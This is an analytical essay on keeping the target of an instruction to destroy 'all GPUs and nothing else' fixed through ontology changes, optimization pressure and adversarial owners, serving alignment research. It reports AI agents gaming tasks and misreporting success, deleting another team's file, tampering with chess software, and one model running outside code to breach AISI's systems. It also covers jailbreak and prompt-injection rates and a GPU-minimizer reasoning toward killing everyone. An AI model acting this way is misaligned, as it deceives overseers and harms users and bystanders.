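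## Keeping the target fixed when the AI's ontology changes

Even if developers find the AI's concept of a GPU, check it against real hardware and attach the goal to it, the concept can later stop matching real GPUs because the AI keeps learning. When the AI reorganises its world model, that concept may split in two, merge with related concepts or disappear.

When an AI's ontology changes, its old goal may have no clear meaning in the new ontology, and the AI cannot plan until the goal has one. Peter de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* also applies the term to people, such as a believer who loses their faith and has to work out which of their aims still make sense. Developers could prevent the crisis by freezing the AI's ontology, but the AI would then struggle to learn about new kinds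 of chip or correct its mistakes about old ones.

### An AI that believes in indivisible atoms

The diamond maximizer is a thought experiment in which a change of ontology goes badly. Its programmers know about atoms but not atomic nuclei. They build a version of AIXI-tl that considers only worlds of indivisible atoms and write a function that counts suitably bonded carbon atoms. The AI has enough computing power to simulate such worlds, and it knows how light striking its webcam becomes data.

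Then experiments produce evidence of nuclei. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus of six protons with electrons around it, and would keep wanting diamond. This AI cannot reach that conclusion, because none of the worlds it considers contains a nucleus. It looks for the simplest world of basic atoms that would produce the same readings, which is probably one where an enormous computer simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the webcam. The AI then tries to increase the amount of diamond outside that computer, and it is hard to predict what this would lead it to do in our world.

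Allowing the AI to believe in nuclei doesn't help if its goal still counts only basic carbon atoms. Suppose it gives a probability of 99.9% to worlds with nuclei and 0.1% to a world of basic atoms. One plan would make a tonne of diamond if there are nuclei and none otherwise. Another would make a gram if atoms are basic and none otherwise. The first plan scores zero and the second scores 0.001 grams on average, so the AI picks the second, just as it would if it gave nuclei no probability at all.

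The same could happen with GPUs. Suppose the goal refers to entries of the type "GPU" in the AI's world model, and the AI later replaces that type with separate entries for circuits, memory and links. It could then look at a building full of H100s, describe every one correctly and count no GPUs. If it still pursued the goal, it would plan for unlikely worlds where the old type still applies.

### Why there is no accepted formula for rebinding

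Someone who knows both the old and new theories can repair the goal by rebinding it, almost without thinking. In the diamond case, this means replacing "carbon atom" with "nucleus of six protons and its electrons", and "bonded" with "sharing electrons". A general formula would have to take any old world model, the goal stated in it and any new world model, and return the right goal for the new one, even for ontologies its designers had never seen.

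No such formula is generally accepted, partly because its ingredients are still unclear. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey meant to bring mathematicians into the field, lists two of them as open questions: what an agent's goals are and what a learned concept is. A formula would also need a theory of how to connect different levels of detail, which is still missing.

One approach is to define the goal in terms of the AI's sensor readings, since the set of possible readings stays the same whatever the AI comes to believe about their causes. De Blanc rejects this because the AI might manipulate the readings. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a formal study of agents that revise their ideas of cause and effect, makes utility a special variable inside the agent's model. It suggests that it is reasonable to assume the agent observes this variable whatever else it sees. This assumption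 is convenient for studying how agents learn, but nobody can give an AI a direct reading of how many GPUs remain in the world.

A more cautious idea is to let the AI use its new ontology for predictions at once, but for its goal only after valuations in the old and new ontologies match. If they never match, the goal stays in the old terms. This protects against a sudden jump. However, valuations in the old ontology are unreliable for things it could not describe, and those are the cases that make the AI change its ontology.

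### De Blanc's method applied to a rack of GPUs

De Blanc's 2011 method is a partial formula for world models with a finite number of hidden states. In these models, at each step the AI acts, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the AI receives a reading that depends on the state.

The method builds a table, φ, which lists for each new state the probabilities of the old states it might correspond to. The value of a new state is then the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities:

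U′(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) × U(old state)

A second table, which de Blanc writes as φ⁻¹, translates from the old states to the new. A program chooses both tables by comparing predictions:

1. It takes a new state and translates it into the old model.
2. It predicts there what an action would lead to, and translates the result back.
3. It measures how far this differs from the new model's own prediction.
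4. It does the same in the other direction, and compares the sensor readings that the two models predict.

The best tables are those with the smallest total difference, which De Blanc measures by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and larger the more they differ.

He tried this on an agent in a corridor that it believed had four positions and that turned out to have five. A rack of GPUs can follow the same rules. Suppose the AI can add or remove one GPU at a time, and its sensor shows only whether the rack is empty, partly full or full. In the old model the rack holds up to three GPUs, which gives four states. The AI then learns that it holds four, which gives five. Since only the names have changed, de Blanc's best table for the corridor applies here too:

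| GPUs in the rack, new model | Matching number in the old model | Translated count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 or 2, about equally likely | About 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |

If the goal is an empty rack, worth 1 when the rack is empty and 0 otherwise, the translation is perfect. De Blanc's agent had a goal of this kind, to stand at the right-hand end of the corridor, and that goal was also translated correctly.

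The translation fails if the goal is to have as few GPUs as possible. A full rack now holds four GPUs, but the AI counts three. Suppose there are two full racks and the AI has time to remove only two GPUs. Taking one from each rack lowers the translated count by 2, while taking both from the same rack lowers it by 1.5. Both plans leave six GPUs, so the goal gives no reason to choose between them, but the AI would strongly prefer the first.

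The method gives this answer because it preserves a state's place in the pattern, such as "one step from full", not the number of GPUs. De Blanc intended it to ignore labels and use only the structure of the two models. This could cause worse mistakes than a wrong count. Suppose the old model had separate states for "laboratory server" and "hospital server", but both responded identically to everything the AI did and gave the same readings. A table that swapped them would score as well as the correct one.

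The method must also match every new state to some mixture of old ones, so it cannot detect that a new device has no counterpart. But a goal can turn out to refer to nothing. Pärnpuu calls such goals "warrantless" and gives the example of an instruction to find the sister of someone who has none.

Colthurst (2013) objected that a translated goal can become a step function. If the new model measures something ten times more finely, ten neighbouring new states may all match one old state, so the value stays flat across them and then jumps. A commenter replied that φ gives probabilities, so the value can change smoothly from one old state to the next. That is right, but the same averaging produced a rack with one and a half GPUs in it.

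The search for the tables also involves chance, because De Blanc's program started from random values and found several solutions that no small change could improve. He kept the best of ten runs. Even with the tables from that run, translating a rack of two GPUs into the old model and back gives "two GPUs" only 28% of the time. He calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. He published it to get other people working on the problem.

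### Carrying the value over by default

Yudkowsky proposes that when X turns out to consist of Y, one should by default value Y as one valued X. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* states this principle without a formula and gives the example of a species that values warmth for its own sake and then discovers that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The species could despair because there is "really" no heat, or it could accept that warm water contains the heat it always contained and keep valuing that heat. By the same principle, an AI that learns that a GPU is "only" transistors and wiring should treat that arrangement of transistors and wiring as a GPU.

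The AI will not necessarily adopt this rule by itself, so developers have to build it in. Arbital points out that an agent that stops caring about warmth is just as consistent as one that starts caring about moving particles. The atomic AI is also consistent when it turns its attention to worlds where carbon is fundamental.

Some rescues are harder because one old concept covers two different things. If the species had used one word for the heat of a fire and the heat of chilli peppers, it would have to decide whether both deserve the old value. "GPU" could split similarly, into a part that matters for training and a part that matters only for drawing pictures.

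A goal can also rest on a false theory. People once thought heat was a fluid called caloric, and someone might have decided that caloric was what made warmth good. After learning that caloric doesn't exist, that person could look for the nearest thing to it, perhaps electricity, or go back to what they cared about before the theory. Arbital describes going back as the more appealing option here.

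Suppose an instruction covers chips above 2,000 TPP because the people who wrote it believed that training depends mainly on fast arithmetic, and the AI discovers that it depends mainly on memory. Redefining the target based on their concern about training would give a better target. But an AI that may do this whenever it thinks people were mistaken can replace any written limit with its own judgement. Arbital lists several possible limits on when an AI may redefine the target, but does not choose between them.

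More recent work gives some reason to hope that a capable AI will keep the relevant concepts anyway. A speaker in *Dialogue*, a discussion of whether there is a natural concept of good, has come to think that the most efficient way to become capable involves learning practically all human concepts and "correcting" them into more coherent ones. The speaker thinks this makes alignment much easier. For GPUs, though, the correction could itself be a problem, because the most coherent version of "GPU" may well be "accelerator", and whether people want that depends on the instruction they gave.

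Developers could also use the old AI to teach its successor. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes training a stronger model directly on a weaker model's labels. An AI with the old ontology could label a large collection of devices for its successor. This passes on the target without a table of matching states, but the successor might learn "whatever the old model would call a GPU", including the old model's mistakes.

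### Three changes that could affect "GPU"

The first of three expected changes is that the AI adopts a more efficient internal representation. An AI that began by listing every chip in a data centre might switch to recording only each rack's power use and network speed, because this lets it predict just as well and much faster. Neither the chips nor anyone's theory of them would have changed, but the AI's model would no longer contain the entries that the goal referred to.

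When researchers set out the diamond problem, they expected the AI to reorganise its knowledge well before it discovered anything new about what diamonds are made of. The argument is at least as strong for GPUs. A new kind of chip takes years to design and manufacture, and someone has to think of a new theory of computation, but an AI can reorganise what it already knows at any moment. It also has a constant reason to do so, because it cannot model everything in full detail. The drop in truth probes' accuracy after a model's chat training may be a mild case of this.

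Some current agents routinely revise their ontology. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes one that plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions. The agent sorts what it sees into objects, types, properties and relations, tracks its uncertainty about the objects, and prioritizes errors in its ontology when it explores. It also treats the goal of the game as a hypothesis to revise, which suits a game whose goal the agent has to discover. An AI with instructions about GPUs should also be ready to revise its interpretation of those instructions, but it cannot learn whether the revision is right just by continuing to act.

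Some concepts survive compression better than others. Wentworth and Lorell apply their guarantee of translation to scientific theories too, so a natural latent of an old theory carries over to a new one that meets the same conditions. They also expect systems that can pass on only limited information to use natural latents. A more compact world model should therefore keep the H100's design as long as it has to predict individual H100s. A model that predicts only the power use of whole buildings may not keep even the design.

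If the AI can describe a new kind of hardware with its existing concepts, it only has to classify an unfamiliar device. The hardware creates an ontology problem when it doesn't fit the AI's categories, for example when a single part acts as processor, memory and network link, which the AI had always counted separately.

A new theory of computation would change the target only if the instruction relied on the old one. If the target is "every device that computes" and a better theory implies that far more things compute than people thought, the target grows even though no object has changed. Defining the target by what a chip can do is safer, because an H100 multiplies matrices at the same speed whatever people conclude about computation or quarks. To apply this definition, the AI still needs to describe the world at a level that includes chips.

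For all three changes, developers can store a procedure for recognising GPUs instead of a pointer to one entry in the world model. A goal that refers to "category 803,844" breaks as soon as the AI renumbers its categories. If the goal instead contains a procedure for recognising a GPU's circuits, the AI can run it again after each change. The procedure must be able to read the new model, though, so developers would need to understand roughly what form future models will take.

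### Carbon-14 and a substrate nobody expected

A change in ontology can raise questions that have no factual answer. When the diamond maximizer learns about nuclei, it also learns that carbon atoms can have different numbers of neutrons. Most have six. Carbon-14 has eight, but it forms the same bonds and can form diamond. While the AI thought of carbon atoms as indivisible, it never had to consider whether the number of neutrons mattered. Now it does, and even complete knowledge of carbon-14 would not settle whether diamond made from it counts toward the AI's goal.

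*How toy models of ontology changes can be misleading* makes this argument with carbon-13. If the training examples of diamond contained only carbon-12, they fit both a rule that counts carbon-13 as diamond and a rule that doesn't, so a method that picks one adds an assumption. The answer has to come from elsewhere, such as a larger purpose that the diamonds serve, the agent's other goals, or its designers' wishes about how its goals should extend. For example, a jeweller would probably exclude carbon-14 because it is radioactive, but someone making long-lived batteries from radioactive diamond might want only carbon-14.

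The same holds for a new computing substrate, a material or process that can do the work of a chip. Suppose somebody discovers that a common coating on office windows can multiply grids of numbers when patterned light passes through it, and that a large window with a projector and a camera matches an H100. The AI knows how fast the glass computes, where all of it is, and that nobody has yet used it for AI.

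Millions of windows now count as accelerators if the term is defined by capacity, but none do if it is defined by the makers' purpose or by actual use. If the instruction aims to make dangerous AI permanently impossible, leaving the windows alone defeats that aim. If it aims to delay the laboratories that exist now, the windows hardly matter, and targeting them would wreck most of the world's offices. Rebinding "accelerator" in this world means choosing between these two policies. An AI that may use the instruction's aim only to exclude doubtful cases, never to add them, would leave the windows alone and accept the loophole.

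In the AXRP interview, Armstrong says that concepts differ widely in how clearly they carry over to a new ontology. Energy has one clear successor in modern physics. Temperature has at least two, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of being hot or cold. The ancient Greek elements of air and fire have no real successor, though the prediction that a rock will sink in a pond still holds. When a concept has several successors, he suggests satisfying all of them to some degree, for example by adding the logarithms of a plan's scores on each.

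Under that rule, a plan that achieves 50% on both readings of "accelerator" beats one that achieves 90% on one reading and 10% on the other, because 0.5 × 0.5 is more than 0.9 × 0.1. Armstrong offers this as a placeholder for a fuller method, and it fails when the readings directly conflict. "All GPUs and nothing else" often produces this conflict, since a window can be a target on one reading and something to protect on the other.

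### Finding the programmers again

If the choice is about purpose, the AI should ask the people whose purpose it is. But it first has to notice that it needs to ask. The atomic AI never noticed, because its goal still gave definite answers. It would be safer for an AI to stop and ask after any change to the part of its world model that the goal uses, whether or not it is uncertain.

After its ontology changes, an AI has to be willing to accept a corrected definition of "GPU". *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) sets out goals that accept updates through designated channels. It calls a goal corrigible if the best actions would be the same even if those updates were guaranteed not to change the goal. An AI with such a goal gains nothing by blocking an update, so developers could redefine "GPU" for it after each change in its ontology.

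But the word "programmers" is also part of the AI's ontology. If the goal describes them as beings made of carbon atoms, and the AI now finds only quantum fields, it can no longer identify the people who were supposed to tell it what carbon is. The AI might instead look for "whoever caused my code to exist", since a causal description doesn't depend on what people are made of. However, for a language model, that description also covers everyone who wrote its training text, and if an AI has rewritten its own code, it covers the AI too.

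Christiano has raised another difficulty with searching for the causes of sensor data. If the AI is advanced enough to reason about distant superintelligences, it may realise that they could be simulating many AIs in its position. The most probable cause of its sensor data would then be whatever those superintelligences chose.

An AI's concepts of things it needs for its own plans may survive a change of ontology better than others. In *Ontology lost purposes and instrumental goals*, Armstrong describes an idea he presents as underdefined, in which an AI programs a helper to protect it while it pursues some goal. Whatever the goal, the helper would need to understand the physical world well and have rules for carrying its task into a new ontology. By this reasoning, an AI would keep good track of the accelerators it runs on, and developers might define the target by similarity to them. The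 AI would also keep track of anyone who could switch it off, including its programmers, but this would not give it a reason to accept their answers.

With a designated channel, the AI could recognize the programmers' messages without a description of people. The programmers could sign each message with a secret cryptographic key, and the AI could check the signature by a calculation on the digits it receives. The result is the same in any ontology. The check identifies only whoever holds the key, so the AI would accept messages from someone who stole it and could not recognize a programmer who had lost it.

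The programmers must also understand the question. "Does category 5,012 still count?" means nothing to them if the category exists only in the AI's new world model. The AI would do better to ask about actual devices that its old and new definitions classify differently.

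## Closing the gaps that a strong optimizer would use

Even if an AI keeps the right target through every change of ontology, the way it chooses a plan can make an otherwise rare flaw in the target's definition likely to come up.

Suppose the AI scores plans by how many GPUs they would put out of use. The score is right for 9,999 of every 10,000 plans, and the best of these earn 100 points. The other plan exploits a flaw in the definition of a GPU, so it earns 1,000 points but leaves every GPU working. If the AI takes the highest-scoring of ten plans, it has about a 0.1% chance of picking a flawed one. With 10,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 100,000 it is above 99.99%, even though the definition is equally accurate each time.

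An optimizer is anything that searches for the option with the highest score, and a strong one searches very widely or cleverly. A customs officer who applies a definition to passing shipments finds the definition's flaws only by chance, but a strong optimizer tends to find them because its search can't distinguish a plan whose score is too high from a very good plan.

### When a measure becomes a target

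According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The number of chips above 2,000 TPP is a fair guide to the world's capacity for training AI as long as nobody is trying to change that number. An AI told to bring the number to zero could change a setting on every H100 so that the chip runs at 1,999 TPP instead of 15,840. No H100 would then exceed the limit, but the chips would keep about an eighth of their speed, and their owners could change the setting back.

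*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives two examples from real systems. An agent playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Language models told to beat a chess program often tampered with the game's software once they worked out that they could not win by legal moves.

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka have recently studied mathematically when this happens. Let G be the true value of an option, M its score on the proxy, and ξ = M − G the error. They looked only at the options with the highest proxy scores, such as the top 1%, and asked how closely M and G were correlated among them. Stronger optimization corresponds to a smaller top percentage.

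The result depends on the "tails" of G and ξ, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. Human height has a thin tail, since nobody is twice as tall as average, while earthquake damage has a heavy one.

| Tails | What happens among the top-scoring options |
|---|---|
| The true value has the heavier tail | The proxy remains useful |
| The error's tail is heavier | The correlation falls towards zero, so further optimization gains nothing |
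| The error's tail is heavier still | The correlation becomes negative, and further optimization lowers the true value, in some cases without limit |

The proofs cover particular families of probability distributions. Applying them also requires knowing both tails, which nobody can measure if the true goal is too complicated to write down. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers cannot tell in advance where a proxy will fail, and should therefore limit how hard they optimize general-purpose AI. This conclusion goes further than the mathematics because it relies on their judgement that the worst case is a plausible default, given that the error can grow in many directions the proxy ignores.

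The GPU example looks unfavourable by this standard. The most good a plan can do is deal with every GPU, but the harm it can do to other things has no comparable limit. Once the goal includes "and nothing else", it covers everything people want the AI to leave alone, so it no longer seems much simpler than a goal about human preferences.

The danger comes from large errors. Suppose no plan's score is wrong by more than some amount e. The best plan then scores at most e below its true value. The plan the AI picks scores at least as high, and its true value is at most e below its score. The chosen plan is therefore at most 2e worse than the best one, however many plans the AI compares. This makes a strong optimizer safer with a definition that is slightly wrong about every plan than with one that is perfect for 9,999 plans and badly wrong about one.

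### Edges and patches

Large errors are most likely in unusual situations, and optimizers tend to end up in them. *Edge instantiation* is the hypothesis that, for most goals people might write down or teach, the highest-scoring outcome lies at an extreme of what is possible. People would see that outcome as a very strange version of what they asked for, or as something else entirely.

Suppose the AI must minimize the expected number of GPUs in an office. Removing the obvious ones achieves most of the reduction. But if an electronic door lock has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a disguised GPU, removing the lock lowers the expected number by another 0.000001. The same applies to the telephones and the lift controls, so the AI scores best by removing all the electronics, which is not what people mean by an office without GPUs.

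Forbidding each bad plan as the developers discover it may not work, as Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains. If the AI's highest-scoring plan is X, and the developers add a penalty P that they think covers everything wrong with X, the next-best plan may be X′, the plan most like X that does not trigger P. X′ probably shares the features that gave X its high score.

In the earlier example, the AI slowed each H100 to 1,999 TPP. If the developers penalise slowing a chip, the AI could have each H100 registered as eight separate devices of 1,980 TPP. If they also count each piece of silicon as one device, the AI could persuade the owners to slow the chips themselves. All three plans leave the hardware ready to use again.

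The researcher Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko behaved in much this way when he used it to design fleets for a wargame around 1980. The rules required each fleet to keep a certain share of its tonnage away from the battle as fuel tenders, or supply ships. Eurisko suggested using warships as the tenders, so that they could replace damaged ships at the front. The organisers changed the rules, but Eurisko won again the next year.

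An AI might do better if it learned from its patches, an idea that *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* discusses. Both bans above are obviously meant to stop people from training AI on the chips. But they give the AI only two labelled examples, and several rules will fit both.

Developers could write the purpose into the rule from the start. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a 2024 report, distinguishes shallow constraints from deep ones. A ban on actions that look like killing would not slow down a determined murderer, so the law defines murder by outcome, intent and cause. For GPUs, "do not just change the speed setting" is a shallow rule, while "leave no chip that its owner could use for training again" is deeper. The deeper rule is harder to evade, but applying it requires the AI to make more judgements, such as whether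 a chip that needs extensive repair still counts as usable.

### How often current agents satisfy only the letter of a task

Current AI agents do something similar when they write software. One agent that had to convert a set of tests to a new format deleted a test it could not convert, then reported that the tests were converted, which was true only of the remaining tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions.

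Tests designed to measure cheating show very large differences between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and records how often they cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rates, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The figures are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%.

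One of the scenarios resembles the GPU task. An agent had to free up storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The deletion freed up space, but the agent's users would have wanted it to leave that file alone.

Even the lowest cheating rate may be too high for an agent that makes many decisions. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the rate should be very close to zero, because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 100 independent chances has a 55% probability of cheating at least once.

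The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests of hacking ability, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters without breaking set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat. When asked afterwards, the models described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. In one case, a mistake in the set-up had made the task impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's systems. The target "all GPUs" could put an AI in a similar position, since it may never be able to confirm that it has found the last one.

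More capable models did not cheat more often in AISI's tests, which suggests that training methods matter at least as much as ability. In the MIRI report *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) argues that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, which is compatible with AISI's finding about frequency.

These results do not show that the models have a hidden goal. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which is based mainly on its author's own work with two Claude models, argues that they have learned a loose collection of habits that make work look successful. It reports this most on difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, and expects much of it to improve within a year. A worldwide search for hardware would be both difficult and hard to check.

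None of these tests involved recognising hardware or acting on physical objects, so they don't measure how often an AI would misapply "GPU". In software, an agent can often access the program that scores it. No program holds the true number of GPUs in the world, but an AI could similarly alter an inventory or an inspection report. The tests do show that a model can understand a task well enough to do it properly and still satisfy only the letter of it, and that how often this happens varies enormously between models released in the same year.

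### The pressure in the word "all"

Even a perfect definition of a GPU would leave an AI with some reasons for extreme behaviour. In the 2022 comments on Yudkowsky's essay, snimu argued that destroying all GPUs once would achieve little, because people would build more. A superintelligent "GPU-minimizer" would realise this, so its best plan would be to wipe out all intelligent life on Earth, and perhaps in the rest of the universe, since any intelligent species might one day make a GPU.

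The argument works for an AI whose only goal is to have as few GPUs as possible, forever. That goal is only half of the instruction, because it omits "and nothing else." Those words must restrict the side effects of the AI's plans as well as which objects it may classify as GPUs. If they restricted only the classification, the AI could still kill people without ever mistaking them for GPUs.

Adding a penalty for harm may not be enough if the goal has no end date. Suppose factories would otherwise make ten million GPUs a year, and the AI counts each human death as equal to 1,000 GPUs. The penalty for killing all eight billion people would then equal eight trillion GPUs, which the factories would take 800,000 years to make, or about 900 years if production grew by only 1% a year. An AI that cares about every future GPU equally would count all those years, so the prevented GPUs would eventually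 outweigh any fixed penalty.

The word "all" also gives the AI a reason to keep seeking more certainty. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody has hidden a GPU, and that a search of every building would miss it one time in ten. The chance that a GPU is still hidden falls to about 9% after one search that finds nothing, 1% after two and 0.1% after three, but it never reaches zero. An AI that maximizes the probability that it has finished will therefore keep searching, and will also gain from removing places where someone could hide a chip.

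### What limits on the goal leave open

The simplest limit is a date. The instruction could cover only GPUs that exist on 1 January 2027 and require the AI to stop a year later. The AI would then gain nothing by preventing future GPUs, which removes the main premise of snimu's argument. In the example above, even an AI that had to prevent new GPUs for ten years could prevent only 100 million. The penalty for ending human life would be 80,000 times the most it could gain. But it could still gain from the death of one engineer if that prevented more than 1,000 GPUs, so a firm rule against harming people remains necessary.

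A deadline leaves GPUs made after it untouched, which was snimu's original complaint. Branwen answered that an act need not guarantee safety forever, and that a long delay is worth having. A deadline also rewards speed, so an AI with a week left has a reason to stop asking people about borderline devices.

A percentage, such as 95% of all GPUs, removes the need to hunt for the last one. But the AI would probably leave the 5% that are hardest to reach, which may include the best-guarded clusters of AI chips. The instruction could specify 95% of computing capacity instead. The AI could also manipulate the percentage. If it cannot reach 100 GPUs, it could have 1,900 new ones built and then remove those, leaving 100 out of 2,000, or 5%. A fixed list of GPUs prevents this. The instruction also needs to specify how sure the AI must be that it has reached 95%, or the AI will again have a reason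 to keep seeking certainty.

Developers could limit the AI's effort by capping the money, energy or machines it uses. Such caps do little against a drastic plan that needs few resources, and the AI could stay within them by getting people or other AI systems to do the work. Developers could instead limit how many plans the AI compares. With ten plans per decision, the AI in the first example has one chance in 1,000 of choosing a flawed plan. After 1,000 decisions, though, the chance that it has chosen at least one is 63%, the same as if it had compared 10,000 plans at once. Maier and colleagues propose limiting training, for example by stopping early to leave a safety margin, but they cannot say how large the margin should be.

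A limit on side effects addresses the harm directly, but someone has to define a side effect. The 2024 report describes an AI that is supposed to have very little effect outside its laboratory. It learns to keep any substance it makes from influencing the outside world, but then sends radio signals to computers elsewhere. The AI can do this without thinking of it as exploiting a loophole, because it is only taking a route that is still open.

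A limit on the AI's impact is harder to set for GPUs because the intended effect is very large. People use GPUs for weather forecasts and medical scans, so a limit close to zero would forbid the task. Whoever writes the limit has to decide which consequences of losing a GPU are part of the task and which count as damage.

These limits work better together. An AI told to deal with 95% of the capacity on a fixed list, with 99% confidence, within a year and without harming anyone, would have nothing to gain from ending human life. But it could still satisfy the instruction by slowing every H100 to 1,999 TPP, because none of the limits corrects a mistake about what counts as a GPU.

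An AI's goal may also lack a limit that was written into its instructions. The 2024 report predicts that training future AI capable of very large scientific projects will produce goals with many parts, some bounded and some not. Any unbounded part would continue to drive the AI after it had satisfied the others. The prediction applies less to an AI that does one narrow job, but finding every GPU in the world is a broad task.

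### People who work against the definition

Hardware designers can also optimize against the definition. Once they see which devices the AI acts on, they can make hardware that it will leave alone, just as Nvidia designed chips that the export limits did not cover. Maier and colleagues discuss a general version of this, called performativity, in which a system changes the environment it learned from, as when a recommendation system changes what its users like. Similarly, a definition that was accurate for all the hardware of 2026 could soon become inaccurate as designers make new hardware to avoid it.

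Designers can most easily remove features that a chip does not need for AI, such as graphics functions. A definition based on how well a chip can train AI is harder to escape, because designers would have to make the chip worse at training.

People can also exploit exceptions. If the AI has to spare machines that vital services depend on, the owner of a large cluster can move a hospital's records onto it. The AI then has to spare the cluster, harm the hospital, or wait while someone moves the records elsewhere. Tightening the exception would prevent this but put some real hospital systems at risk. Keeping the definition secret would slow such efforts, but people could work out much of it from what the AI spares, and outside experts could not check it for mistakes.

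Owners can also change how a device looks to the AI without changing what it does. An adversarial example is an input altered, often very slightly, to make a learned classifier give the wrong answer. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers in a small colour photograph by a weight of plus or minus 0.01, adds the results, and answers "GPU" if the total is high enough. Moving every number up or down by 0.01 at random usually changes the total by about 0.04, because most of the changes cancel out. Someone who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change and move the total by about 15. A classifier could therefore pass any number of tests with random noise and still fail against a person trying to fool it.

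Neural networks are more complicated, but similar methods work on them, even with solid objects. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier labeled as a rifle from most angles. They knew the classifier's internal workings, but an owner trying to hide a GPU might not.

Language models are vulnerable to adversarial prompts. Gray Swan (2025) reports a month-long contest with AISI in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave and succeeded 62,000 times (about 3.4%). In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded. The models and tasks were different, so the difference between the two rates does not measure progress. The most resistant model in November misbehaved in 0.3% of attempts. If attempts are independent, 1,000 attempts against that model have a 95% chance of producing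 at least one success.

An AI looking for GPUs would also read labels, manuals and inventories written by the GPUs' owners. An owner could hide an instruction in them, such as an order to record the building as empty. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports Gray Swan's finding that attacks that plant instructions in what a model reads succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

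The AI would be harder to fool if it relied less on evidence that owners control. Owners can quickly rewrite a manual or repaint a case, but a large training job always draws a lot of power and releases it as heat. Power and heat reveal only chips that are in use, so the AI would have to open boxes to find unplugged accelerators stored in them.

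## Testing the specification before relying on it

Developers can find many faults in a specification by testing the AI on devices whose correct labels they know. First they need to decide how rare its errors must be, and for a worldwide search they must be extremely rare. As an illustration with invented round numbers, suppose the world has 10 billion devices, 100 million of them targets, and the AI is right about 99.9% of each class:

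| | Targets (100 million) | Other devices (9.9 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly | 99.9 million | About 9.89 billion |
| Misclassified | 100,000 missed | 9.9 million wrongly included |

The AI's list of targets would contain 109.8 million devices, 9% of which would not be targets. The two error rates are equal, but false positives are 99 times as common as false negatives because there are 99 times as many non-targets as targets. To include fewer than 1,000 non-targets, the AI could misjudge no more than about one in ten million of them.

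The mistakes would also cluster by product. An AI that misjudges one home router will probably misjudge every other router of the same model, so a single popular product could account for most of the 9.9 million.

### Agreeing on the labels

First, several engineers examine each device on a bench and label it independently, without seeing the AI's answer. If five engineers split three to two over the Taalas chip, a majority vote would hide that the chip is a borderline case. The developers should record the split and score such devices separately, since the right response for the AI may be to ask a person. They should also find out why the engineers disagreed. One engineer may have overlooked a circuit, or the definition may need another sentence.

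Wrong labels limit what the test can measure. If the engineers mislabel one device in 10,000, a perfect AI will appear to make 100 mistakes in a test of a million devices. Re-examining every device on which the AI and the engineers disagree corrects most of these false errors, but misses any devices that both got wrong.

### Holding out hardware families and later years

Testing on a random sample of the labelled devices is too easy, because photographs of the same card can end up in both the training set and the test set. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, measured this effect in an old silver mine. They trained networks to locate a person from a phone's readings of small distortions in the Earth's magnetic field. They scored the networks by precision, the share of a network's guesses for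 a location that were right, averaged over all locations.

Across 112 network configurations, the median precision was 0.992 on a random sample. It fell to 0.797 on data from a phone not used in training, and to 0.532 when the person carrying the phone was new as well. Random samples were also a poor way to choose between networks. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on the random sample, those with higher scores tended to do worse on new phones and people.

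Platte and colleagues returned 34 months later with a phone that had not been on sale during training. They tested 299 unchanged networks, and 95% of these scored above 0.39, which is about 16 times better than guessing but far below what the random sample had suggested.

For GPUs, the developers could leave wafer-scale chips out of the AI's training data and test it on them, or train it on hardware up to 2023 and test it on later products. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, a 2026 review, also recommends splitting data by date and keeping the data used for tuning separate from the final test. Holding out wafer-scale chips is harder with a language model, because it has probably already read about them. The fairest test would use prototypes and products that appeared after the model's training data ended.

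### Devices designed to be misjudged

Next, a separate team tries to fool the AI with empty display cards, accelerators in plain boxes, harmless servers with large coolers, and adversarial examples. The team's failure is good evidence only if the same team would have fooled a flawed AI.

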